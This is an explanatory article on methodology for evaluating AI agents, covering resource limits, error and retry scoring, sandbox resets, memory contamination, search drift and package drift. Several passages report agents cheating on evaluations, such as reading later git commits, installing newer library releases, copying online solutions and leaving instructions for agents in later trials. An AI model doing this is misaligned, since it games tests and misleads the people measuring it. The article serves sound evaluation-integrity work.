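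Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed machine resources and the hard limit on them separately, and choosing both so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a hard limit of three times the specification. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic used this setup for its published Claude Opus 4.6 result, with 5 to 15 attempts per task in staggered batches.

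However, a p-value of 0.40 means only that the experiment didn't detect a difference. Scores still varied by just under 2 points across the moderate range of settings, and some of that variation may be real. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

A documented limit may also differ from the one the machine enforces. *AOS-Bench* records a memory limit of 8 GiB for each container, but the containers could exceed it. Evaluators should therefore check the measured peak memory use as well as the configuration file.

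Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, and suspects that this is because traffic affects the model's response times. It hasn't measured the effect, so its size and cause are unknown. Anthropic's advice to spread trials over several times and days is sensible even if response times aren't the cause, since load can also change the model's arithmetic.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

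For Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, the maintainers raised a task's time or memory limit if the reference solution or grader barely fitted within it. They set the new limit to at least 1.5 times what the solution and grader needed. This ensures that the known solution can run, but an agent may need much more time and memory because it explores and makes mistakes while looking for a solution.

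Version 3.0 followed in July with 74 new tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's contributors, reports that some of these tasks failed because their budgets were too small. The contributor also ran reference solutions in parallel and back to back, which exposed failures that hadn't appeared in a single clean run. This check is useful on any evaluation machine, because a failure under these conditions by a solution that passes when run alone points to a fault in the machine or the task.

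For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose settings that wouldn't affect the final results. They gave every task the same eight-hour time limit and raised the processor and memory allowances.

The team reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, but its announcement doesn't give the rates. It says that the strongest models never or rarely reach the time limit. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum output length, but Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

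The team also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so the difference between a model's scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 doesn't isolate the effect of the new limits. Evaluators can now tell from the version number whether old results are still usable. The team increases the first number when the agent's resources change, and evaluators must then rerun the trials. It increases the second when only the grader changes, and evaluators can then regrade the saved work.

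A long limit also protects a score from quota delays. In the earlier example, a 30-minute trial would take eight hours only if 960 trials ran at once. But a stuck agent can occupy a machine for a whole working day, and the score no longer rewards speed. In June, the team had gone further with Terminal-Bench Challenges (2026), a separate set of projects that have no time or resource limits and cost about $1,000 or more per task.

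### Three ways to count infrastructure errors

Even with generous limits, some trials end because a container crashes or a provider has an outage. Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks once each. It passes 282 and fails 188, and the other 30 trials end in infrastructure errors. Its score is 56.4% if the evaluator counts those 30 as failures and 60% if the evaluator excludes them.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
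|---|---|---|
| Count errors as failures | 282/500 | 56.4% |
| Drop them | 282/470 | 60.0% |
| Run those tasks again | 282/500 to 312/500 | 56.4–62.4% |

Dropping the errors is equivalent to assuming that the model would have passed 60% of the lost tasks, the same rate as on the others. If it would have passed only 20% of them, a complete run would have scored 288/500, or 57.6%. Anthropic found that most crashed trials would have failed anyway, which suggests that the true score is often nearer the bottom of the range.

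Benchmarks use all three rules. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whether the agent or the infrastructure caused it, because changing the denominator can inflate scores. *TerminalWorld* (2026) publishes the pass rate both with and without errored trials, which made up 2.5% to 5.5% of the total in one experiment. Publishing both figures is easy and shows readers how much the choice matters. In safety tests, an evaluator may count an error as safe behaviour, which can make a model look safer.

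Inspect stops a run at the first error by default. If the evaluator sets it to continue, it leaves samples with errors out of the score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one error and one judge reply that the harness can't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on two of the four samples. The `score_on_error` setting makes Inspect grade whatever an agent had produced before an error. If that work is incorrect, the accuracy falls to 33%.

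The count of ungraded results can also be too low. If a task has two trials, and one passes while the judge's reply for the other is unreadable, Inspect's default method gives the task a score of 100% and reports no ungraded samples. Evaluators who run several trials per task should therefore count missing results trial by trial.

Evaluators also need to decide what counts as an infrastructure error. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) treats running out of memory as the agent's failure, while Anthropic counted containers killed for exceeding their memory allocation as infrastructure errors. One workable rule is to attribute the failure to the agent if it exceeded a published hard limit, and to the infrastructure if the container failed while within its limits. Similarly, a timeout could count as an infrastructure error if the trial would have finished on time without the waiting.

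### Why errors affect some tasks more than others

Errors often affect the same tasks, so dropping them can do more harm than if they occurred at random. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) lists five Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests timed out at every reasoning setting in both harnesses it compared. The study kept these tasks in the denominator, so they lowered both harnesses' scores equally.

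Errors can also affect one harness more than another. In *TerminalWorld*, some containers couldn't install new packages, which stopped harnesses that needed to install their own tools. Terminus-2 didn't need to install anything and worked normally. If an evaluator dropped the runs with errors, the harnesses would be scored on different sets of tasks. One solution is to compare harnesses only on tasks that all of them could start, and to report how many tasks each couldn't start.

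Longer trials are more likely to be interrupted. If the harness crashes at a random moment, a 60-minute trial is six times as likely to be running as a 10-minute one. Tasks that take longer are often harder, so dropping interrupted trials tends to raise the score.

### How retries raise a score

Rerunning interrupted tasks can bias the score if retries are more common after attempts that were going badly. In the simplest case, a harness doesn't distinguish errors from wrong answers and retries every failure once. A model with a 50% chance of passing on each attempt then gets a second attempt half the time, and its expected score rises to 50% + 50% × 50% = 75%.

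The bias can remain even if the harness retries only genuine crashes. Suppose an agent uses one of two methods on a task, each half the time. The first needs little memory and passes 80% of the time. The second needs more memory than the current limit allows, so it always crashes, but it would pass 20% of the time with enough memory. The agent's pass rate with enough memory is therefore 50%. Counting crashes as failures gives 40%, but retrying until a trial finishes gives 80%, because the harness discards every attempt that used the second method.

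UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns of this problem and recommends checking whether retried samples have significantly different results from the others. That check can find some biases but would miss this one, because the agent passes 80% of the trials that finish, whether they are first attempts or retries. To remove the bias, the evaluator would have to raise the memory limit and rerun every trial of the task, including those that had passed.

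Retries are much safer when the error has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour, as in a provider outage. *Accelerate Bench* reruns trials after such failures and reports how many there were. It scored 768 runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks. Another 349 runs ended without a usable result, including 215 in which requests to the model still failed after repeated retries. When a task had more than three valid runs, the benchmark used the three most recent, regardless of score. This prevents an evaluator from repeating a task until the agent gets a good result.

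Evaluators should set the maximum number of retries before the run and decide how to count a task that still has no result. If they can't rerun the lost tasks, they can report the whole range, from 56.4% to 62.4% in the example. The range is as wide as the error rate, so a 6% error rate could erase or double a 3-point lead over another model.

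## Resetting sandboxes, databases and agent memory

A retry repeats the first attempt only if the harness has undone everything that attempt changed. Emptying the agent's working folder isn't enough, because an agent with a command line can leave state outside that folder by installing software, starting programs that keep running after the attempt ends, writing to a database or logging in to a website.

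### What a careless reset leaves behind

| State | A reset that misses it | A reset that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Emptying the working folder but not temporary folders or folders shared with the host | Discard the container and its attached storage |
| Version-control history | Restoring the original code but keeping the repository's later commits | Copy the repository from a clean image |
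| Background processes | Restoring files while a program that writes to them still runs | Stop the whole container or virtual machine |
| Database rows | Deleting the records that the task normally creates, but no others | Restore the whole database from a snapshot |
| Browser logins | Closing the window but keeping the cookies | Create a new browser profile and test account |
| Package stores | Rebuilding the container but attaching the same download folder | Use a read-only store with fixed versions |
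| Conversation history | Giving the agent a new task in the same session | Start a new session |
| Long-term agent memory | Starting a new session with the same memory store | Turn memory off or restore it from a snapshot |

Background processes can undo a correct reset and are easy to overlook. In Casheekar and Tangirala's replay, restoring the service before the delayed write had finished would have let the write reach the next trial. Six of the ten benchmarks they reviewed don't specify what happens to unfinished work when a trial ends. In one of these, RE-Bench, agents can run long computations in the background. Another, OSWorld, returns its virtual machine to a snapshot before each task, but its documentation doesn't cover services outside that machine.

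A thorough reset between trials removes state left over from a trial that has ended, but it doesn't help with concurrent state, which comes from a trial that is still running. Suppose two agents share a shop's database, and one has to cancel the latest order while the other places a new one. The first agent may cancel the wrong order. When the first agent's trial ends, the harness restores the database and deletes whatever the second agent has done so far. Parallel trials therefore need separate copies of everything they can change.

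Evaluators can also be wrong about which trials are separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 evaluation agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They reported this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, which tests AI models.

### How leftover work changes scores

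In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of correlated failures. It also reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage from the git history of earlier trials. Git, a version-control program, keeps a copy of every committed change. If an agent commits its fix and the harness restores only the current files, the next agent can find the fix with a single command. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks this advantage affected or how much it raised the score.

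Agents may also leave each other advice. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an August 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute about a cyber test in which one agent left instructions and files that agents in later trials found and used.

Leftover work can lower scores too, even when it is nearly correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 environments in which an earlier agent had declared a task complete but failed the hidden tests. In each trial, they gave a new agent a separate copy of one of these environments and the original request, without mentioning the earlier attempt. The table compares agents' success rates when starting from leftover work and from clean code, on the 90 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

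| Agent | Clean start | Failed work left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Qwen-3.8-Flash ranked last when it started clean but second when it started with the leftover work. On 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where the leftovers included installed software and running programs, success rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points.

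The agents read the earlier changes and mostly accepted them. None discarded the work and started again. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed DeepSWE trials, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the agents could pass most of those tests from clean code. In one trial, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, saw them pass and submitted without changing a file. From a clean start, it had passed all 11 hidden tests that this code failed.

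These drops show that a score from a dirty sandbox can be lower than the clean score, so evaluators can't treat it as an upper bound. The size of the drops doesn't estimate the bias in an ordinary contaminated run, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose failed work that looked finished. Half of the DeepSWE environments already passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. In an ordinary run, many earlier trials would have passed and left a working solution behind.

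### Answers built into the task image

A fresh container removes what earlier trials left, but it also restores any answer the benchmark's designers left in the image. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a review of its own test logs. In the review's introduction, Hamin and Edelman call it "solution contamination" when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution.

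SWE-bench Verified tasks come from real bugs that developers have since fixed, and each task gives the agent the project's code from just before the fix. If the image contains the project's full git history, it also contains the fix. CAISI's *Background* notes that users of the benchmark found agents searching that history for information about later changes to the code.

CAISI then searched its own logs with an AI tool and had people check the successful cases the tool flagged. Claude Opus 4 had viewed later commits in some trials, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the official fix for its own task. In one trial, the model searched the commit history for a string from the tests and found a later commit that changed how the tests checked small decimal numbers. CAISI also found that agents had discovered a solution string in a configuration file in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.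 The review's percentages of successful cheating cover other routes, such as answers that agents found online, so they don't show how much these leaks raised scores.

An answer inside the image is part of the recorded input, not hidden shared state, so comparing repeated runs won't expose it. Evaluators have to inspect the image to find the answer.

In response, CAISI moved its coding evaluations offline and limited agents in its cyber evaluations to installing packages and visiting approved sites. Going offline doesn't remove answers already inside the container. For those, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing git histories, deleting files that reveal solutions and correcting configuration files. It also recommends protecting the files used in grading. SWE-bench Verified already restores its tests before grading, so agents that edited them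 gained nothing.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports the same leak of later commits in other benchmarks built from public projects: SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-PolyBench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual. SWE-PolyBench's published images no longer have the problem, but the code for building them still does, so rebuilding the images from that code could bring the leak back.

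There are two main ways to clean a repository. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, deletes the git directory before the agent starts and creates a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history only for grading. This is simple and thorough, but the agent loses the older history that a human developer would use to understand the code. Superconductor, a software vendor, keeps the history up to the task's starting commit. It removes all other branches and tags, along with links to other copies of the repository. It then clears git's log of recent positions and deletes the commits that nothing points to any more. Without these last two steps, the fix can remain on disk even though it no longer appears in the ordinary history.

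### Memory shared between users

An agent with long-term memory can carry information into a new sandbox. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) measured how often one user's harmless request changed the answer another user received. It tested two systems, both running GPT-4o at temperature zero. One, EHRAgent, writes code to answer questions about hospital records and stores past questions and their code as examples for later ones. The other assists users of a simulated Slack workspace and keeps everyone's conversations in its context.

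The researchers wrote 34 instructions that made sense for one user but not for others. For example, one user wanted a count of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". They paired each instruction with up to three later tasks from other users and ran every task with and without the first user's interaction in memory, repeating each pair three times. They counted a trial as contaminated if the interaction made the result worse.

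They divided the effects into three types. Semantic contamination changes what the agent takes a term to mean, as when "last year" becomes the past 12 months instead of the calendar year. Transformation contamination changes how it processes or presents a result, as in the "nonzero" example. Procedural contamination changes its method, such as counting each patient once instead of counting every procedure.

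| Contamination rate | Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Hospital records (eICU) | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All types | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |
| All types, after text cleaning | 41% | 33% | 6% |

For the last row, a language model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove instructions that applied only to one user. This worked well on Slack, where the memory contained only messages. EHRAgent's memory also contained code, and the instructions remained in the code. One user asked for the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, without its sign. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The rewrite removed the user's instruction but kept the code, so a later user who asked for the signed change got 26 instead of −1.

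Procedural instructions were the hardest to remove from the hospital systems because they can shape a whole program. A different way of counting, for example, can affect how the code combines tables and in what order, whereas a rounding rule may be a single function call. Users would rarely have noticed the problem on eICU because nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers.

The study's design makes these rates a poor estimate for an evaluation. The researchers chose later tasks that resembled the first user's request, and EHRAgent retrieved four of only five stored examples, so the researchers expected it to retrieve the misleading one. They used only later tasks that the agent passed without the extra memory, so memory could not improve the score. On Slack, a judge checked whether the agent had followed the earlier user's instruction, which is a looser standard than whether the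 final answer was wrong.

This could still happen in a benchmark run. Benchmarks often contain many similar questions with different formatting rules, and an agent with memory could apply one task's rounding rule to the next. Repeated trials of one task are even more alike, so an agent would probably retrieve its earlier solution, which would help if that solution was right. Memory could raise scores across repeated trials of a task but lower them across different tasks, and the average might hide both effects. It is safer for an evaluator to discard the whole memory store than to try to clean it.

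### Pass rates by trial number

Suppose an evaluator runs each task five times in the same container without a reset. The agent passes 40% of first trials and 60% of later ones, where it finds useful leftovers from earlier trials. The reported score is (40 + 4 × 60) / 5 = 56%, although the agent's pass rate from a clean start is 40%. Adding trials increases the bias, and with ten per task the score would be 58%.

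An evaluator can detect the problem by calculating the pass rate separately for each trial number. Here the rate is 40% on the first trial and 60% on each of the other four, whereas independent trials should differ only by chance. With 100 tasks, the 20-point gap is about 3.7 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. With 20 tasks, it is only 1.6 times, so the evaluator would need more data. These figures assume that the later trials are independent of each other, which they may not be. Comparing first and later results task by task avoids that assumption.

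The pattern could also be due to timing, if all the first trials ran while the server was busy. To check, the evaluator can run extra trials in fresh containers alongside the later trials. If the extra trials pass 40% of the time, the old containers are the likely cause.

Equal pass rates across trials don't prove that the trials are independent. Suppose half of the first trials pass, and leftover work gives each later trial an 80% chance of passing after a pass and a 20% chance after a failure. The pass rate is then 50% on every trial. But the agent passes all five trials on 20% of tasks, compared with 3% if the trials were independent, and the design effect is about 2.6. An evaluator can look for this dependence by comparing trials that followed a pass with trials that followed a failure. The same comparison in fresh containers shows how much of the difference comes from some tasks being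 easier than others.

The rates will also look equal if even the first trial inherits files from an earlier run. Leaving a marker in one trial and searching for it in the next can catch some of these cases.

### A reset procedure

The following steps cover every row of the table of leftovers.

1. Start every trial, including retries, from the same fixed image for that task, and don't attach any folder that another trial can write to. Epoch AI notes that each SWE-bench question needs its own sandbox to match the code just before the fix.

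2. Give each trial its own accounts, passwords and database. If a service allows only one account, keep each trial's data under a separate name, or run those tasks one at a time with a reset between them.

3. Turn long-term memory off, or restore it from a snapshot taken at the same moment as the environment's. If the two don't match, the agent may remember actions that never happened in its new environment, or have no memory of changes that did.

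4. Remove any shared service that agents can write to. If a task needs one, run a private copy for each trial.

5. When the agent stops, wait for its unfinished operations to end, or cancel them and confirm the cancellation. Casheekar and Tangirala suggest keeping an "open-effects record", a list of operations that might still change something, with an identifier for checking each one. Then grade the result, save the evidence and destroy the environment.

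6. Check that the reset worked. Compare the new environment's files, database, running processes and memory with a record of the clean state before the agent starts.

The order in step 5 matters because grading can change the environment too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose grader reset the database and ran the reference solution to find the correct final state, but did not restore the agent's version afterwards. This did not affect the benchmark's own harness, which used the grade from that first check. The researchers' harness graded the trial again after the session, so it read the reference solution's database instead of the agent's. An agent that made no changes and only said goodbye therefore passed the database check. Running a do-nothing agent on every task is an easy way to test both the grader and the reset, and any pass needs an explanation.

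A more demanding check tests whether restored environments also behave alike. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) replaces the model with a fixed script, so the model's choices can't vary. The script runs in five restored copies and once in the original environment, which continues from the same point. All six runs must end in the same state with the same grade. This can reveal a missing background process that a comparison of files would not detect.

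If an evaluator can't separate some trials, the remaining option is to count each group of connected trials as one observation. This makes the error bar more accurate but doesn't remove any bias from the score.

### Evaluations that test memory

Some evaluations measure how well an agent learns from earlier attempts, so resetting its memory would defeat their purpose. *VRL-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on computer-control tasks with a limited number of trials, carries a record of failed trials into later ones. Under its rules, the record includes invalid actions that reached the environment and produced feedback the agent could see, but not commands the harness rejected before sending or the agent's private reasoning. Because the harness saves this record, the shared state is part of the documented input and no longer hidden.

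When a task deliberately carries state from one session to the next, all other state still needs a reset. AgentCanary, one of the benchmarks that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed, keeps state between the sessions of a single multi-session task but isolates it from other tasks. Each sequence of connected trials should start from the same memory snapshot, and the evaluator should count it as one observation when calculating the error bar.

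In these tests, the evaluator may hope to see the pass rate rise with the trial number, so a rise can't also serve as a warning of leftover state. A comparison without memory, which *VRL-Bench* includes, can distinguish improvement due to memory from improvement due to leftover state. If the agent also improves from trial to trial with its memory off, under the same sandbox procedure, something other than its memory is probably carrying information between trials. Changing the order of tasks between sequences guards against the simpler explanation that the later tasks were easier.

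## Retrieved documents, downloaded packages and incidental context

A harness can reset its own sandbox but not the search engines, websites and package registries that an agent reaches from there. Their responses depend on the date and sometimes the location of the request, and the model processes them like any other part of its prompt. Unless the harness saves these responses, nobody can check later what the model received.

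### Search results that change

Search engines replace many of their top results within months. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sent the same questions from two public datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, to a search engine about three months apart. It measured overlap as the number of pages in both top-three lists divided by the number of different pages across the two lists, so lists that share two pages score 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA. The study's method for judging answers still met its error target, so the new pages were apparently about as useful as the old ones.

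*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared search results collected about two months apart. The overlap was 45% for ordinary search and lower for search tools that write their own summaries, though the topics covered stayed largely the same. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images, notes that results also vary with location and search provider, so two laboratories may get different pages on the same day.

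When a search tool summarizes what it finds, most of the variation between runs can come from the search results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeated queries to Reddit's generative search. In small communities, two runs of the same query returned identical sources 24.6% of the time. When the sources matched, 74.8% of the summaries were nearly identical, compared with 0.01% when the sources differed.

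The correct answer can change too. *LiveSearch* (2026) tracked 109 finance questions from 14 to 16 September 2026, and the correct answers to 76 of them changed at least once. *EverydayBench* (2026) has a judge check agents' claims against the live version of the pages they cite. When the judge regraded the same saved outputs, the average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30. An evaluator who graded one agent immediately and an equally good one a month later would see a false gap of more than seven points.

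*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends running all the compared agents within one short period, then saving and publishing the raw search responses. This makes the comparison fairer and lets others check it, but an agent run later will still search a different web.

### Document stores and approximate search

Moving the search to a private document store removes outside changes, but rebuilding the store's index can still change the results. The store uses an embedding model to turn each document and query into a vector, a list of numbers, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Comparing a query with every document is slow, so large stores often use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common method, HNSW, links each document to nearby documents and follows those links towards the query, skipping most of the collection. The links depend on random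 choices and on the order in which the store adds documents, so two indexes of the same documents can miss different close matches.

*ContextNest* (2026) deliberately provoked this effect by running 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 documents and rebuilding the index with the documents in a new order after every five repeats. The results varied for 40 of the 50 queries. For the least consistent query, the retrieved sets of documents overlapped by 21% on average. These figures don't show how often results change in a store that nobody rebuilds. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) adds that parallel arithmetic can introduce variation because it can change the order of additions, as batching does on a model server. Saving the finished index as well as the documents removes the variation caused by rebuilding.

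Adding documents can change results even when the search method is exact. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) expanded a collection from 100,195 documents to 9.8 million and gave the same questions to Qwen3-32B. The model's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with an embedding-based search tool, probably because some new documents displaced useful ones. With BM25, a keyword method, accuracy rose from 3.49% to 5.42%. BM25 gives rare words more weight, and a larger collection lets it estimate more accurately which words are rare.

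### Agents that find the answers online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied what happens when an agent's search returns the test question and its answer. They tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks. They counted a trial as contaminated if the agent retrieved a page from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and the page's address contained the benchmark's name.

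| Benchmark | Contaminated trials, range across three agents |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), difficult expert-written questions | 3.36–3.44% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.99–1.20% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 1.90–4.15% |

The paper's summary figure of about 3% is therefore too high for SimpleQA. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole HLE score is only about half a point because so few questions were contaminated, though that could still decide a close ranking.

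Blocking one site doesn't remove every copy of the answers. Restricting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA. The excluded pages may have included legitimate sources as well as pages containing answers. The filter relied on pages' own date information, so it could let later material through.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) tested how well a model could use search results to forecast 150 events whose outcomes were already known. With a proper snapshot of older material, the model did as well as the market prices at the time. It beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, when the results were filtered only by publication date, probably because later information had leaked through the filter.

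Leaks on the web can also make one evaluation affect another. If an evaluator publishes logs that contain the questions and answers, a later agent may find them. But Han and colleagues asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, so an agent that repeats their test may score lower even if it is no less capable. Dataset owners sometimes include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers exclude the data from training, but some people had removed it before uploading their copies.

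An agent can also find the answer through a package manager. CAISI found two SWE-bench Verified tasks in which OpenAI's o3 succeeded after reading a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. One way o3 did this was by installing the latest release of the library and reading its source. On Cybench, GPT-5 used solutions from the web to solve three challenges, and o3 did the same for one. CAISI warns that its search may have missed other cases.

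Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguished pages that only mention a benchmark from pages that reveal an answer. They ran the Tongyi Deep Research agent on six medical benchmarks. It found explicit answers to about 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, 8% on the medical part of MMLU, and at most 3% on each of the other four. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19% of cases at the turn when it found a leaked answer, and in 79% one turn later. The 19% is low partly because the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

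They report that contamination raised scores by up to 4% on a 149-question subset of HLE. That figure seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.83%) and its score on those where no benchmark-related address appeared (20.78%). The comparison is valid only if both sets are equally difficult. The detector found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so copying them could have added at most two points.

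A high leakage rate doesn't always mean a large effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it.

### Frozen document collections

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus for testing search agents without the live web. They started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find online. They gave each question and its answer to o3 and asked it to find supporting pages. They dropped questions if o3 gave no usable evidence or if they couldn't download a page, which left 1,005. Human annotators checked the evidence, searched for more where necessary, and approved 830 questions. The researchers then added related but misleading pages from web searches, which brought the collection to 100,195 documents.

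Because every agent searches the same documents, an evaluator can change either the search tool or the model and keep the other fixed. The table shows accuracy with two search tools.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
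| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks fourth with BM25 but last with the embedding-based tool. Comparing complete products on the live web would mix the model's quality with that of its search engine. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents directly, its accuracy reached 93.5%, so most of its errors when searching came from failing to find the evidence.

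How much of each document the tool displays also affects accuracy. In the main tests, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. Letting GPT-4.1 open full documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%. Repeating the test therefore requires the same display limit as well as the same collection.

Searching a frozen collection is more orderly than searching the web. The benchmark includes only questions for which o3 or the annotators could find evidence on downloadable pages, and the researchers chose nearly all the documents with those questions in mind. Agents never encounter changed pages or sites that block them, and the benchmark can't test whether they find the latest information. The collection's small size seems to matter less for comparing search tools, since the embedding-based tool still beat BM25 in the larger collection of 9.8 million documents.

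Newer collections are larger and less tailored to the questions. *CORE* (2026) describes one version with 6.1 million Wikipedia pages from November 2023 and another that searches 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the benchmark. *OWE-Bench* uses dated snapshots of research papers and software packages. In an audit of 300 search sessions for papers and 300 for packages, three paper sessions and one package session returned material that was too new or couldn't be dated. The snapshots don't recreate the search rankings of the time, and they slightly favour papers and packages that became prominent later.

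### Recorded tool responses

Recording keeps the real web's responses but covers only requests someone has already made. The harness stores each tool call with its result and returns that result when an agent makes the same call again. This works well for replaying a fixed transcript, but a new agent may search for "Beijing hotels" where the recorded one searched for "hotels in Beijing". The harness must then return an error, call the live service or make up a response.

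*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests travel-planning agents, describes calls with no exact match in its recording as "unavoidable", even though its designers collected many responses in advance. For these calls, a language model writes a plausible response based on up to eight similar recorded ones. The harness saves it separately, so the original recording contains only real results. *Firefly* (2026) also has a model write responses, but only for calls that differ slightly from a recorded one, and it rejects calls that request something new. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones.

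Each way of handling a miss can distort the score. Returning an error penalises an agent for trying an approach the recorded agents didn't use, even if it would have worked. Responses invented by a model may be wrong, and the evaluator must also keep that model's version fixed. Live calls bring back the drift the recording was meant to remove. A frozen collection can answer any query, so it is usually the better choice for comparing new search agents. Recordings suit services that an evaluator can't copy in full, such as a booking system, provided the evaluator reports the number of misses.

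Some replay tools don't replay everything they record. In a test of *NovaFabric* (2026), the replayed program received the stored model response but tried to contact the original server for its tool call, because the software stored tool responses but never used them. Running a replay with the network disconnected exposes this kind of fault.

### Package drift and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 audit

Installing a package without naming its version normally gives the latest one, so the same command can install a different version a month later. A lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, prevents this as long as the registry still has those versions.

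Buchanan and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. Twelve tasks had drifted because packages, websites or other outside resources had changed. Sixteen had instructions that didn't match the grading, and eight had environment faults such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault.

Among 19 agents run on both versions, scores rose by as much as 12 points on the new version, although the two weakest agents did slightly worse. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved more than three places. Old scores are therefore poor predictors of scores on the new version, but most broad comparisons between agents still hold.

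Drift explains little of the rise. The following averages come from the pass rates that Buchanan and colleagues give for each repaired task.

| Fault in version 2.0 | Tasks | Average change in pass rate after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or grading, with or without other faults | 16 | +24.6 points |
| Environment only | 4 | +5.0 points |
| Drift only | 8 | −4.6 points |

In five tasks with wording or grading faults, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%, often because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. In six of the eight tasks with only drift, the repair changed the reference solution but not the instructions or tests. Agents may already have been working around the problem, since, unlike a fixed script, they can look for another download when a link breaks. The largest fall, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on `overfull-hbox`, where a broken build had left the grader without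 the correct answer and it had accepted bad solutions. Most of the other changes in this group were small enough to be due to chance.

Rerunning the reference solution regularly is an easy way to check for drift. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because language models that reviewed the tasks often disagreed about which ones had drifted. Rerunning the solution can still miss a change in a package that agents use but the reference solution doesn't.

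Teams do not always identify drift in the same tasks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that its team repaired because of drift. Buchanan and colleagues classed four of them as drift, listed two under other faults and left three out of their repairs. The Laguna team also stored its own copies of the outside dependencies for seven tasks, which greatly reduced failures from registries' rate limits. A local store with fixed versions can also keep agents from downloading a release that contains the fix.

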